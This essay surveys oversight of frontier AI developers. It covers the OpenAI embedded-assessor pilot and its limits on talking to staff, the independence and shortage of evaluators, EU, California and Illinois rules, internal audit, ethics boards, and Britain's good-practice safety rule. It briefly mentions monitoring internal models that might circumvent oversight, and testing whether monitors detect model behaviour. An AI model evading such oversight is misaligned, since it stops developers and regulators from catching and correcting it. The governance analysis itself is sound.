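- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

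Most of this work concerns what models do and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors detect it. None of the four tasks is to judge patching, staffing or safety culture, though an assessor may come across a badly run security team.

The restrictions on talking to staff make such a discovery less likely. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, includes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that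 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it especially restricts reporting on unquantified measures. If five engineers say they have stopped reporting problems because nobody listens, there may be no document that proves them right. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to these disclosures an essential part of the pilot.

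Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. If he is right, the dismissals weakened the channel before the evaluators arrived, whatever the reason for them.

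Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He hopes it will lead to something better, which is possible, since Anthropic's terms also became more generous during negotiations. In early December the pilot was only a few weeks old, and Apollo's work was due to continue into 2027, so there was no record by which to judge the pilot.

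### Too few reviewers, and who pays them

Few organisations can do this work, and METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI, and its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported this limitation.

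To protect trade secrets, the companies discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at the same time. Only a few dozen people are suitable, so such a rule would force developers to compete for them and could make the shortage worse. It would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company neglects a precaution its rival treats as standard. The Federal Reserve's specialist teams compared banks with one another to find such differences.

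Funding could increase the supply of reviewers but also make them more dependent on developers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar question about independence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence.

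An expert who depends on the company under review may still find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Dependence is a bigger problem when the company uses the review to reassure the public, because readers cannot easily tell whether a favorable review is accurate or lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Nonprofits with their own funding come closer to this standard than business partners do.

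### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with unquantified measures more directly than most company policies do. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and to explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

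The code also requires a developer to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on reports. A developer can provide evidence on all of these without estimating how much a good culture reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

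These duties are separate from the decision to accept a risk, and a poor result on a staff survey does not automatically make a model unacceptable. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, would have to treat a poor culture as a failure in its own right. It could learn from the Federal Reserve's experience with banks, which complained that they could not tell what examiners expected.

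The code also allows for the shortage of reviewers. It generally calls for independent outsiders to evaluate models with severe risks, but exempts a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This is practical while there are few evaluators, but a company that does not want an outside review may find it easy to conclude that nobody is qualified.

Developers have begun to publish their own documents on how they meet these duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

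California's law requires a reporting channel that is less tied to company policy than Anthropic's. Large developers must let staff who work on severe risks report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company must update the person monthly on its response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee does not have to quantify the danger or show that the company broke a promise, but the danger must be catastrophic, and the law might not protect a technician who patches laptops.

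In Illinois, developers will face annual audits from 2028. What an auditor can object to will depend on the standard used. If the standard is the developer's own published framework, the auditor can check whether the company patched its machines as often as it promised, but can't object if the company made no promise about patching. A company might then make its promises vaguer so that the audit is easier to pass. An outside standard would avoid this, but much of frontier AI safety has no agreed standard.

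Courts may also end up judging a developer's culture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but a company that might have to explain neglected precautions to a judge has a reason to record why it rejected them.

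### Internal audit and ethics boards

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a more ordinary solution, internal audit, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors work for a company and examine whether its risk management works, but they are independent of its senior managers and report to the board. In the standard corporate model, the first line is the teams that run the systems, the second is the specialists who help those teams manage risk, and the third is the internal auditors.

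For patching, the first line would install the updates and the second would set deadlines and track delays. The auditors would sample machines, count how many had missed the deadline and find out why. They could also go beyond compliance and criticise the policy itself, for example by telling the board that the deadline was too generous. None of this requires an estimate of how patching affects the risk of catastrophe. Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers.

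Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers may capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where few people know both how to audit and how models are trained. Schuett argues that developers should copy an established practice before inventing new ones. His case rests on other industries, but even there the Federal Reserve found poor internal audit at some large banks after years of supervision. Nobody has tested whether internal audit reduces catastrophic risk at an AI developer.

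*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the choices a company has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, and about how binding its decisions are. It does not recommend one design. An ethics board can consider any kind of reason, including that the company is neglecting something it can't measure. If the board's decisions are only advisory, though, the company can disregard them.

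Two cases show how fragile such boards can be. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested about its membership. The board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, lasted longer. In 2022 a majority of its members advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway after a school shooting, nine members resigned, and the company then paused the project. Publicity from the resignations apparently stopped the plan after the board's formal advice had failed to. Resignation is not a dependable way to protect routine safety work, because each member can resign only once.

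A board would be harder to ignore if the company had to reply in writing to every recommendation it rejected. The company could still disagree, but its replies would create a record that directors, regulators or later investigators could read, much like NASA's written dissents. Writing a reply would also take far less time than a new round of tests. No arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to give reviewers a general right to a written reply.

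### Good practice that a calculation cannot excuse

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, protects many unquantified measures without a committee. A 1974 law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE expects them to start with relevant good practice, meaning the standards of control it recognises as satisfying the law in that situation. Comparing costs and benefits becomes useful only after that, usually to decide whether to do more. An employer cannot omit established good practice on the grounds that a calculation puts its benefit below its cost.

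This reverses the burden of proof for measures such as patching. In the invented example with filter A and patching B, the developer left out patching because nobody could say how much it reduced the risk. Under the British rule, the developer would have to patch first if regulators recognised patching as good practice, and would then calculate whether it also needed a better filter. The developer also couldn't use patching to make up for a failed test, because every developer would have to patch anyway.

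Beyond good practice, the British test still favours safety. An employer must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit is D, the employer can refuse only when

cost / benefit > D.

HSE has no single value for D, but British nuclear guidance refers to factors of up to about ten for serious risks to the public. In the case of the American reactor vents, the stronger vent cost $2.03 million and had counted benefits of $0.78 million, a ratio of 2.6. The filtered vent cost $16.13 million and had counted benefits of $1.34 million, a ratio of 12. With D at ten, a regulator would require the stronger vent but not the filter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the same decision by weighing unquantified factors. But most countries with such reactors had fitted or planned filters, so a regulator applying the British rule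 might have called filters good practice and required them before anyone calculated a ratio.

Much general security work at AI developers would suit this approach, because good practice already exists in ordinary computing. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certification scheme, requires organisations to install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days. A regulator could apply that deadline to a frontier developer now. An inspector could check it without specialised knowledge of AI, so the shortage of qualified evaluators would matter less.

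A required list can also preserve bad practices. Security experts once recommended regular password changes, but British government advice now discourages them because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. Companies may also do the minimum the list requires and nothing more. HSE tries to avoid some of this by treating good practice as a starting point and not assuming that common industry practice is good enough.

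No regulator has tested the rule on frontier AI. It would help least with precautions specific to AI, such as monitoring the models a company uses internally, because developers began this monitoring recently and still do it in different ways. A regulator could wait for good practice to emerge, but the companies' own habits would then largely determine what it could later require. It could instead set a provisional standard now and revise it as embedded evaluators learn which practices work. Those evaluators would need to be free to compare companies and publish their findings.
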